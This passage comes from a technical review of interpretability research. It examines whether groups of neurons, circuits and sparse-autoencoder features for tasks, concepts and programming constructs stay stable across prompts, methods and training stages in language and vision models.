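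The task may also be too broad to have one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the wording, difficulty or subject matter of four tasks and found a separate circuit of heads and MLP blocks for each version. They then kept only one version's circuit and tested it on another version. Out of 136 pairs of versions, both circuits worked on each other's version in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about a box. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for indirect object identification cluster by the format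 of the prompt.

Pooling the examples can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic prompts with the box prompts and searched for a single circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, this circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the circuits found for each task alone. Those separate circuits failed on each other's task, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. Nearly all the links in the mixed circuit came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it combined two mechanisms that would have been mistaken for one.

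These failures can be consistent with the finding that heads and blocks are not specific to one task, because the tests differ. Rai and colleagues kept a circuit's links and replaced the signals through all other links, while Li and Subramani removed whole units. Two tasks can need different links between the same blocks, in which case removing those blocks harms both tasks. Superposition could also produce this result, since one block can hold different features for different tasks.

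Superposition is a less convincing explanation of why neurons seldom recur. If it were the main reason, the autoencoder's features should recur much more often than neurons, but they mostly didn't, except in addition. Redundancy could also contribute. When several neurons can perform the same function, as in the community that determines the word after "an", small differences between prompts may change which of them reach the top 10%.

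### From tasks to concepts

Concept groups, like task groups, need to be compared with other groups, but the percentages found for tasks don't apply to concepts. A task specifies what the model must produce, often in a fixed format, while a concept such as "bee" is a property of the input. Many concept groups are also consistent by design. LAPE and Wilam's binary masks admit only neurons that fire on a large share of a concept's examples, but a neuron that fires each time needn't contribute each time. Single-image paths suggest that contributions vary within a class, since the paths for pictures of a tench differed depending on whether an angler was holding the fish.

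Measurements of how far the groups for different concepts overlap are more common. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, examined word meanings in RoBERTa-L, a relative of BERT. Their 221,184 units include outputs of the attention and MLP blocks as well as hidden neurons. They scored each unit by how well its activation picked out sentences that used a word in a given sense, then compared the top 1% of units for each sense:

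| Sense | Compared with | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| chair (seat) | table | 0.458 |
| chair (seat) | bed | 0.361 |
| chair (seat) | cup | 0.341 |
| chair (professorship) | fellow | 0.371 |
| chair (professorship) | director | 0.297 |

Two random groups of this size would score about 0.005. A score of 0.458 means the "chair" and "table" groups share about 63% of their units. The two senses of "chair" have different neighbours, so the groups reflect more than the word. However, each group is the top 1% of units, or about 2,200, and the typical sense had only seven units that identified it very accurately. Most of the overlap is therefore between weak detectors, and the best detectors for "chair" and "table" could still be different.

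Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, did similar work on 12 kinds of fact in Llama-2 7B, such as a person's mother or a company's chief executive. For each kind, they chose the 3,000 MLP units that best distinguished it from the others. The groups for "father" and "mother" shared 2,053 units, probably in part because the prompts named many of the same people. "Occupation" and "sports position" shared 297, compared with about 11 expected by chance.

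The overlap between groups didn't fully predict the damage from removing one. Removing the group for the sport a person plays greatly reduced accuracy on their position in it, but removing the group for position did not greatly reduce accuracy on the sport. Removing the group for a star's constellation made answers about which continent a landmark is on less accurate. In the 7B model, removing one group sometimes even improved answers about another kind of fact. Removing a group usually lowered accuracy on new facts of its own kind, but not to zero, and Liu and colleagues infer that different facts of the same kind depend on different neurons.

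### Overlap between programming languages

Kargaran and colleagues found that the neuron groups that LAPE identifies for programming languages can overlap in their effects, as those for C# and Java do. In CodeLlama 7B, removing more than 12,500 of a language's neurons sometimes harmed other languages more than the language itself.

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, tested whether the model could still write working programs. LAPE's groups did badly. Removing the Java neurons from Llama-3.1-8B slightly improved its Java, and removing the Python neurons hurt JavaScript much more than Python. Yin and colleagues then scored each neuron by the size of its activation multiplied by the size of the loss's gradient. A neuron joined a language's group only if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other. The table gives the percentage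 of problems for which at least one of three attempts worked:

| Neurons removed | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 47.6 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| C++ (2,290) | 6.7 | 31.7 | 48.2 | 25.0 | 31.1 |
| Java (1,008) | 43.3 | 27.4 | 45.1 | 35.3 | 45.7 |
| Python (4,656) | 29.3 | 36.6 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 9.2 |
| Go (315) | 38.4 | 49.4 | 44.5 | 4.3 | 43.9 |

These groups are more specific than LAPE's, but the degree varies by language. Of the five groups, C++ has a specificity gap of about 31 points, Go 27 and JavaScript only 9. Removing JavaScript's own neurons lowered its score by 18 points, while removing Python's lowered it by 32. The selection rule puts each neuron in at most one group, so the Python and JavaScript groups share no neurons, but this does not guarantee that their functions are separate.

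Some of the side effects may be general damage, since removing 2,290 random neurons lowered the JavaScript score to 25.0, further than removing the C++ group did. The C++ group's effect on Java is better supported, because the same random removal left Java at 42.1. Yin and colleagues also found 12,087 neurons that scored highly for every language. After they removed these neurons, the model solved no problems in any of the five languages, compared with 8% to 21% after they removed as many random neurons.

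The link between Python and JavaScript also depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removing the Python group cut the Python score from 76.8% to 43.9% but lowered the JavaScript score only from 98.2% to 97.0%.

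## How far does the list of neurons depend on the prompts, the method and the stage of training?

A neuron that responds to `for` loops activates by different amounts depending on the variable names, the depth of nesting, the length of the snippet and the surrounding code. Its response to "for loop" is therefore a distribution that depends on which prompts the researcher chooses. If every test prompt has its loop on the first line, a neuron that responds to first lines can end up on the list of loop neurons.

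Wilam argues that both usual ways of choosing prompts have problems. Handwritten templates keep everything around the concept constant, so the results may hold only for those templates. Passages of real text vary freely, but nobody can describe exactly what population they represent, and they have no matching set that lacks the concept. Calibrated concept profiles are a compromise in which a program generates the prompts and varies their properties at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files.

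### Building a calibrated profile

Wilam built profiles for OpenCoder-1.5B, an open code model with 24 layers and 147,456 MLP neurons. These are hidden units, unlike the "neurons" in CSP-Atlas. The method has five steps:

1. **Set A** has 720 snippets that contain the construct, such as `for x in range(n):` followed by a body. Eight basic shapes of loop each appear in 90 different surroundings.
2. **Set B** has 720 snippets with the same keyword in another role. The word "for" might appear in a comment, a string or a variable name, or in a comprehension, which is a loop written inside a list or similar expression, such as `[x * 2 for x in items]`.
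3. **Set C** is ordinary code, generated without regard to any construct. It shows how much each neuron's activation usually varies. Wilam measures this spread separately for 20 kinds of position, which combine four types of token with five parts of the prompt.
4. **Subtraction.** At the construct's first token, Wilam takes each neuron's mean activation over set A, subtracts its mean over set B, and expresses the difference in units of the neuron's ordinary spread. The profile is the list of these numbers, one per neuron.
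5. **A second draw.** The program generates sets A and B again, with the same eight shapes in new surroundings. The distance between the two profiles is the unit of noise.

Suppose a neuron averages 1.4 on loops and 0.6 on other uses of "for", and its ordinary spread is 0.4. Its entry in the profile is (1.4 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 2. A second neuron averages 5.4 and 4.6. The difference is also 0.8, but its spread is 8, so its entry is only 0.1. Ranking by raw activation would put the second neuron first.

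The 5% of neurons with the largest entries, 7,373 in all, form the construct's group. Wilam measures overlap as the share of one group's neurons that also belong to the other, so two random groups would overlap by 5%. Groups for the same construct from the two draws of prompts typically overlap by 84%, which is the practical ceiling for any comparison.

### What the checks found

Wilam ran nine checks on the method, two of which could have ruled it out. One shuffled the labels of sets A and B, and the other split a single set in half and treated the halves as different sets. For each of the 31 constructs tested, the real profile was at least six times as large as nearly all the false profiles these two checks produced. The profiles were also repeatable. Those from the two draws had a median cosine similarity of 0.986, where 1 means the profiles point in the same direction. Usually, 56 prompts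 were enough to closely match the result from all 720.

The other checks found several ways in which the profile depends on the researcher's choices:

- **The mixture of prompts.** Wilam reweighted the prompts so that the surroundings occurred in different proportions. This typically moved a profile 2.34 times as far as redrawing the prompts did. The median cosine similarity with the original was still about 0.91, so most of the profile survived.
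- **Neighbouring constructs.** For eight compound statements, including `for`, `while` and `with`, sets A and B differed in which other constructs they contained. Correcting this moved the `for` profile by 2.95 units of noise and the `with` profile by 5.50. It changed which neurons were in the `with` group, but not noticeably for `for`.
- **Length.** Adding code before the construct affected about half the neurons for `for` and `with`. Part of this came from the method, because a longer prompt moves the construct to a different kind of position, where Wilam uses a different spread.
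- **The kinds of position.** When Wilam used fewer than 20 kinds, the new groups overlapped with the old ones by a median of 73% to 87%, depending on the version. For between 78 and 167 of the 169 constructs studied, the overlap was lower than between two draws of prompts.

The noise unit is too small for some purposes. Both draws use the same eight shapes, so their disagreement leaves out the effect of choosing different ones. Wilam calculates uncertainty by resampling the shapes, but for 33 constructs the resulting intervals were still too narrow.

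A finding that a neuron belongs to the `with` group is therefore incomplete unless it states the mixture of code and the definition of ordinary behaviour used. Nobody knows how much earlier neuron lists would change under similar tests.

### Where the neurons for `for` are

The overlaps between groups show whether the model represents the word "for" or the idea of a loop. For comparison, the companion study *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) reports that typical constructs share 13% of their neurons.

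| Groups compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| two random groups | 5% |
| a typical pair of constructs | 13% |
| `for` in a loop and `for` in a comprehension | 25–27% |
| an indented `for` loop and one that isn't indented | 49% |
| two draws of the `for` loop prompts | 87% |

Even within one model, there is no single group of neurons for `for`. OpenCoder uses different tokens for an indented `for` and one at the start of a line, and the groups for these two tokens lack the near-complete overlap expected if groups depended only on meaning. The groups for loops and comprehensions also overlap far less than they would if groups depended only on the word.

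The neurons in the `for` group lie in all 24 layers and are concentrated among neurons that belong to the groups for many constructs. Each of the 169 groups contains 5% of the neurons, so the average neuron belongs to about 8.5 groups. The neurons that belong to the most groups are up to five times as likely as average to be in the `for` group.

To test whether the groups matter, Wilam used 16 constructs with positions where the grammar determines or constrains the next token, such as the colon that ends the first line of a loop. Removing a construct's group raised the loss at those positions by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing 7,373 random neurons did (95% interval 0.10 to 0.70). That difference makes the correct token about a third less likely. For `try`, the difference was 5.95 nats. However, removing the group raised the loss more than removing any of 320 random sets for only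 eight of the 16 constructs.

This is good evidence that the groups are necessary on average, but they may not be specific to one construct. The `for` group tends to include neurons that serve many constructs, so removing it could also impair the handling of `while`, `if` and many other constructs. Li and Subramani's comparison with other groups would test this.

The results also can't show that only a few neurons respond to `for`, because the 5% cut-off is a convention that selects 7,373 neurons for every construct, whatever the model does. The profile for `for` suggests a broad response. The top 5% of neurons account for only about half the sum of the profile's squared entries, compared with 39% in an untrained copy of the model, and the other half is spread over some 140,000 neurons.

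The choice of method may also affect which constructs seem related. In CSP-Atlas, the single-statement constructs clustered together. In OpenCoder, exceptions and warnings formed clear clusters, as did comprehensions, but statements didn't separate from expressions. Some of the strongest links between categories joined a statement to a builtin that does a similar job, such as `del` and `delattr`. The two studies used different models, units and prompts, so any of these could explain the difference.

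### Neurons that change while behaviour stays the same

A list of neurons also depends on the stage of training. In the companion study, Wilam followed groups of neurons through 35 saved versions of OpenCoder, from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens of training text. None of the 169 groups settled at any point, although Wilam had predicted before looking at these data that most would.

By 84 billion tokens, 4% of the way through training, the model's loss at the tested positions had mostly stopped improving. Of 24 series of measurements, 20 stayed flat from then on and four rose. However, the model came to depend more on each construct's current group. Removing that group increased the loss more than removing random neurons did, by 0.06 nats at 4 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end.

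The groups' members kept changing during training, though more and more slowly. Near the end, about 30% of a typical group changed over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, in addition to the 16% that differs between two samples of prompts. Only 14% of the neurons in a typical group after 84 billion tokens of training were still in it at the end.

Wilam removed the old groups from the final model to test whether they still mattered. This raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons did, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42, so the test did not distinguish the old groups from random ones. It covered only 14 constructs, so a modest effect is still possible. A list from early in training would probably be of little use for removing a construct from the finished model.

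Of the neurons that left a group, 57% later returned, compared with 17% of similar neurons that were outside the group at the same time, so the turnover wasn't a steady replacement of old neurons by new ones. But no earlier group ever reassembled. Wilam describes the current group as a changing sample from a lasting pool of neurons that can represent the construct.

Little of the turnover comes from neurons near the 5% cut-off moving in and out of the group without any real change. In 92.5% of the cases where a neuron left the group, its entry fell by more than it differed between the two draws. Groups with five other cut-offs, including the top 1%, also kept changing, as did the full profile.

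The result comes from only one training run of one model. After seeing the data, Wilam corrected the rule for detecting a settled group, because the original rule gave false positives near the end of training. In simulations, the corrected rule caught 99% of groups that settled suddenly, but it missed those that began settling gradually at 1 trillion tokens or later.

Smaller groups of neurons chosen by their contribution may be more stable. Wilam discusses work by Yao and colleagues on how language models learn to match verbs to their subjects. During training, the set of important neurons shrank from 555 to a few dozen, and most of those then stayed in the set, while the attention heads involved kept changing. Choosing neurons by contribution rather than by response may therefore change how stable the list is, as well as which neurons are on it.

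It is unclear why the groups keep changing. One theory is that random noise in training moves the weights in directions that don't affect the loss. If so, the groups for common constructs should change more slowly, but they didn't. Wilam finds more support for the idea that many sets of neurons can do the same job and that training moves between them.

### Different circuits for the same computation

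Equivalent solutions also make it harder to find circuits in a finished model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines a copying task in five models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model must then supply the target word. The task is the same whether the words are common or rare, so any difference between the circuits comes from the choice of words.

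The researchers used four sets of words that differed in frequency, plus a mixed set. For each model and set, they ran a search three times, with new prompts each time. The search removes links between attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time when the output barely depends on them. Circuits from different sets had an average overlap (intersection over union) of 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. On their own, these figures could suggest that the models have separate circuits for common and rare words.

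Repeating the search with the same set of words changed the circuit almost as much as using a different set. Overlap between runs was only 0.013 to 0.032 higher with the same set than with different sets. In the largest model, as few as 21% of links appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits performed equally well on one another's prompts.

The researchers then tested the links that appeared for only one set of words by adding each set's unique links to a core of links common to all five sets. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by about 76 percentage points on the set the links came from and 73 on the others, so the links unique to one set were useful for all five. In all but the smallest model, links found for at least three of the five sets recovered nearly all the accuracy of the full circuits.

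A test that never detects specialisation would give the same result, so the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two different rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy a word from the prompt or recall an answer from a memorised table. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and links specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct. It can't detect differences inside an MLP block, where common and rare words might still use different neurons.

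Changing a prompt's sentence template can affect the circuit more than changing the words within the template. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Sparse training, which can make circuits smaller, didn't fix this dependence on the template.

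The copying results show that low overlap alone doesn't prove that two templates use different computations. But Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for one version of a task often fails on another, so at least some of the differences between circuits matter. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the task in endless ways.

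Some of the variation comes from the scoring method. EAP-IG, which Li and Subramani used, multiplies the average gradient along a path by the total change in the activation. This is inaccurate when the activation changes unevenly. For example, if the activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and to 1 in the second, while the gradient is 2 and then 0, EAP-IG gives a score of 1 × 1 = 1. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each step's gradient by that step's change, which gives 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.8, the actual effect on the output. When they repeated the search on new samples of prompts from the same template, their circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG.

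### Circuits with a guarantee

To build a certified circuit for an image class, Anani and colleagues start with 50 pictures and run the circuit search 1,000 times, each time deleting each picture with 60% probability. A neuron is "certified in" if the search selects it more than 95% of the time and "certified out" if the search rejects it that often. They leave undecided neurons out of the circuit.

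They prove that these decisions would stay the same after a limited number of pictures were added, removed or replaced. If p is the deletion probability and τ is the required share of votes, the number is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this is log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one picture out of 50. It does not cover a completely new set of pictures. For language tasks, the guarantee covered up to 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts, but with a deletion probability of 99%, so each search used only one prompt on average.

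In the image classifier ResNet-101, the certified circuits were smaller than ordinary circuits and seemed more accurate. They recognised 95% of the pictures in their own class with 34% of the neurons. Ordinary circuits recognised 83% with 70% of the neurons, and the intact network recognised 78%. On a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits scored 94% and the intact network scored 7%.

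Each circuit was tested only on pictures assigned to its own class, which makes these scores less impressive. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100% on crocodiles. Another test set shows objects outside the network's classes, so no answer could be right, but the certified circuits still gave the expected class 98% of the time. This suggests that removing the other neurons biases the network towards the circuit's class. Tests on pictures of other classes would measure that bias.

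A neuron can also be important without being selected consistently. For "digital watch", the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the undecided ones responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues regard the undecided neurons as spurious, and dropping them improved the circuit's score. But a classifier may use wrists as evidence for watches, as ResNet50 uses petals as evidence for bees. A neuron that matters only when a wrist is visible would then be selected inconsistently, and the certified circuit would omit part of how the network recognises a watch.

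## Are neurons the right units for grouping?

Most of the groups described so far are lists of neurons. If a network stores its concepts in superposition, these lists are inherently flawed, because the neurons chosen for one concept also represent others.

### Two neurons and three concepts

Imagine a layer with only two neurons, which respond to three kinds of picture:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
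|---|---|---|
| bee | 1 | 0 |
| daisy | 0 | 1 |
| train | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Trains, bees and daisies each have their own direction in the plane of possible activations, so the next layer can tell them apart. Both neurons fire for trains, so both belong to the "train" group. This group works as a detector, since neither a bee nor a daisy activates both neurons. But ablating it to remove trains would also remove bees and daisies. Ablating the "bee" group, which contains only neuron 1, leaves a train with activations of 0 and 0.71, which look like a faint daisy.

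Directions reduce the problem. If the researcher deletes everything along the "train" direction, a bee's activations change from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), so the network keeps half the bee signal. A better method is to first work out which concepts are present, using the kind of subtraction that separated the five features in Elhage and colleagues' network. A bee's readings are 1 along "bee", 0.71 along "train" and 0 along "daisy", so subtracting 0.71 from each leaves only "bee" above zero, and there is no train to remove. Concepts that occur together still cause errors, because a bee on a daisy gives (1, 1), and its strongest reading is along "train" even though there is no train.

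Many neurons in real language models appear to respond to more than one concept. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, and that only 5,203 of them captured more than half the variance in the neuron's activation. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a small Gemma model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. In *NeuronScope* (2026), the passages that activate one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B form several well-separated clusters by meaning.

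### Finding directions with and without labels

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018. To find one for "striped", a researcher records a layer's activations for striped pictures and for random ones, then trains a linear classifier to separate them. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. Its dot product with the gradient of the network's "zebra" output shows whether a small step towards "striped" would raise that output. If the step would raise it for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, "striped" gets a score of 0.9 for "zebra". The Visual Concept Connectome uses the same idea to link concepts in different layers.

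A classifier can usually find some direction that separates two sets of pictures, so Kim and colleagues compared their results with vectors fitted to random sets. The vector also depends on the examples, so if most of the striped pictures show animals, the vector may partly detect animals.

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. In the standard version, the autoencoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list of feature activations a, then tries to rebuild x from them:

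a = ReLU(W × x + b)

x̂ = D × a + c

Training adjusts the weights W and D and the offsets b and c to minimise

squared distance between x and x̂ + λ × sum of the values in a

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features. Each column of D is one feature's direction. For the two-neuron layer, an autoencoder with three features could learn the directions for bee, daisy and train. Another common version of the autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero.

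Researchers can then trace circuits of features instead of neurons, as Marks, Rager and colleagues did in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The features never reconstruct the neurons' activations perfectly, so these circuits may need an extra unit for the remaining error, which has no interpretation.

### Which is easier for people to recognise?

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) describe an early comparison of neurons and features in a language model, made by Bricken and colleagues in 2023. One of the researchers rated 162 neurons and features, using examples from across each one's range of activation, and found the features much more interpretable. Because only one person had done the rating, Colin and colleagues ran a larger test on image classifiers, with 481 participants.

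They chose 80 neurons from ResNet50 and 80 from VGG16, and paired each neuron with a direction. For each neuron, they recorded its whole layer's activations on the 300 images that activated the neuron most. They then found ten directions using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates activations as sums of a few patterns without negative values. They picked the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images.

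In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction, and nine contrasting images. The participant then chose which of two new images belonged with the first set. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Network and contrasting images | Correct for neurons | Correct for directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, weakly activating images | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, images from similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
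| VGG16, images from similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Colin and colleagues changed the contrasting images because people could solve some of the original trials without seeing the pattern, such as by noticing that only one set contained monkeys. They consider the change only partly successful. In both networks, people did better on directions from deeper layers, but their performance on neurons showed no significant trend with depth. The directions also mattered at least as much as the neurons to the networks' outputs, according to a gradient-based score.

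This is good evidence that a more recognisable direction often exists close to a neuron. But the researchers fitted each direction to images already selected using a neuron, and chose the most common pattern among them, which probably favoured coherent results. They leave open whether directions learned from a whole layer would do as well. Participants were also right about neurons more than three-quarters of the time.

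The directions also don't correspond to small groups of neurons. Colin and colleagues scored how concentrated each direction was, from 0 for equal weight on every neuron in the layer to 1 for a single neuron. The average score was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 512 neurons, a direction with equal weight on about 195 of them would score 0.40.

Features can also be hard to interpret. Colin, Oliver and Serre found that features from self-supervised vision transformers, which learn without labels, were consistently less interpretable than those from supervised ones (*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, 2026).

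### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons underrated neurons by measuring MLP outputs instead of hidden activations, and by using a noisy attribution method. They compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They measured the difference between the logits of the two verbs.

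For each of four sentence types, they scored units in much the same way as Li and Subramani, using 300 pairs of prompts whose subjects differed in number. They kept the highest-scoring units, set the others to their averages, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. They also ablated the circuit and kept everything else. A perfect circuit preserves the whole preference in the first test and leaves none of it in the second.

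With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than feature circuits to do equally well. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, which treats several of the model's non-linear steps as fixed multipliers when it calculates the gradient. RelP also corrects for double counting in the MLP blocks, where the model multiplies two signals. If the signals are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but multiplying each signal by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so RelP halves the gradient.

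With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, matching the autoencoder's features. RelP also needs one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for the paper's version of integrated gradients. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons did nearly as well as the features.

The tie may not extend to other tasks. Li and Subramani's feature circuits had about a tenth as many units as their neuron circuits, though removing them had no more specific an effect. Even for verb agreement, the neuron circuits have few neurons but many links. When Arora and colleagues ranked the links among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 links to preserve just over 80% of the model's preference.

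The neurons' labels also vary in how well they fit the task. One important neuron has an automatic label about chemical production for its positive activations, but its label for negative activations lists French words such as the singular verbs "va" and "pourra", which fit the task much better. Looking at only one sign of the activation would hide this difference.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer in two steps, the model must get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Their search found 257 neurons with high scores for this question. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

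They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. The "state" group did not change the top answer.

In most of 50 such questions, varying a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is strong evidence that the neuron helps the model get from a state to its capital.

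The support for the groups as a whole is weaker, because the researchers used fewer than a tenth of the neurons and picked a separate multiplier for each group. They chose the neurons partly because their descriptions were clear. The "Dallas" group has two neurons. One responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so removing them would probably affect more than Dallas.

### One pattern with several names

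In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the classic examples of polysemantic neurons. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that what looked like unrelated concepts packed together was mostly "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends one pattern to new cases.

The main example is the neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for cats and cars. In 2020, Cammarata and other researchers reported that they could find no subtle property connecting its responses. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape found in both. Researchers could test this by checking whether V shapes in pictures without cats or cars activate the neuron, and whether editing the V out of a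 picture of a cat weakens its response.

Cammarata also blames weak tools for viewing neurons and InceptionV1's architecture, which overloaded its later layers. With ordinary architectural improvements and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were reportedly easy to interpret.

Even if the V-shape account is right, grouping neurons by class remains a problem, because the neuron would still enter both the "cat" group and the "car" group, and removing it could harm both. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat the set of inputs that activate a neuron as a concept, so whether the neuron is polysemantic depends on the human vocabulary used to describe it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, also allows for concepts that people have no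 words for.

In Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. To find out what a neuron does, they trace the small circuits around its individual activations and cluster these circuits into "modes". Most neurons have one mode, but one neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) had already used circuits to split polysemantic neurons. A researcher who knows a neuron's modes could add it to a concept's group only for the relevant mode, much as NeurFlow lets one neuron belong to several groups.

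*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows programme, supports part of this argument. It examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to seemingly unrelated inputs but promotes the word "John" both when the text calls for the writer of the fourth Gospel and when it calls for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Some of the separate clusters in *NeuronScope* might similarly lead to one output, which clustering the inputs can't reveal.

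But a single output can serve several concepts. Removing the "John" neuron to erase the model's knowledge of the hacking tool could also damage its answers about the Gospels. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. Their results therefore give more support to interpreting individual neurons than to finding a small group exclusive to one fact.

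### Objections to the Goodfire argument

In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls Cammarata's post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. His objection is about how much work remains, so neurons could still be the right place to start.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tests the claim about sparsity. Tigges and colleagues used a model that sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, raised the loss by 2.9%. All the sparsity figures came from that one model, so inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 other open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit.

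In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many in total. This makes it harder to fully explain a prediction in larger models, even if each neuron still has a clear meaning.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the results depend on which prompts the researchers used. This matters because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron with one mode on ordinary text could have another on text that nobody tested, and Wilam's results show how much the choice of prompts can change a neuron's profile.

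### Grouping features instead

Features can be grouped too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues built attribution graphs, which link features that influence one another, and grouped related features to make the graphs readable. Their features came from cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate the computation of the MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues used a different method, model and type of unit, and their six groups for the Dallas question match those of Lindsey and colleagues. However, Arora's team already knew which steps to look for.

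*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) builds circuits of features for images. It starts from the features in the last layer that most affect the class score, then selects those in the layer before that most affect them, and so on. The researchers compared feature circuits with neuron circuits in three vision transformers, averaging over circuits of different sizes. A score of 100% means that the circuit alone fully preserves the class score:

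| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| chosen neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| chosen features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The features do much better than neurons here, and 16 non-experts also found them more interpretable. But these circuits use the residual stream, so the "neurons" seem to be its coordinates rather than the hidden units of MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from residual-stream coordinates needed far more units than those built from hidden activations, so the gap could be much smaller with hidden units. The necessity test was less informative, because removing random features or neurons alone eliminated 78% to 90% of the score.

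Zhang and colleagues combine features by requiring all of them to fire at once. In one experiment, they measured how well features identified photographs of tench. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the tench and little else. The best single feature scored 0.446, and five features together scored 0.768. As with the two neurons for "train", a combination of features can be specific to a concept even when none of them is specific on its own. Combining features helps with detection, but ablating all five would also remove whatever else each of them does.

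They also examined which features contain others, meaning that one fires on nearly all the inputs that activate the other. In 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, they looked for features that matched the first letters of words. Words beginning with "st" all begin with "s", so the "s" feature should contain the "st" feature. This held for only 0.8% of 58,104 such pairs. In 39% of pairs, the same feature matched both prefixes. The features for single letters were often too broad. One for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox".

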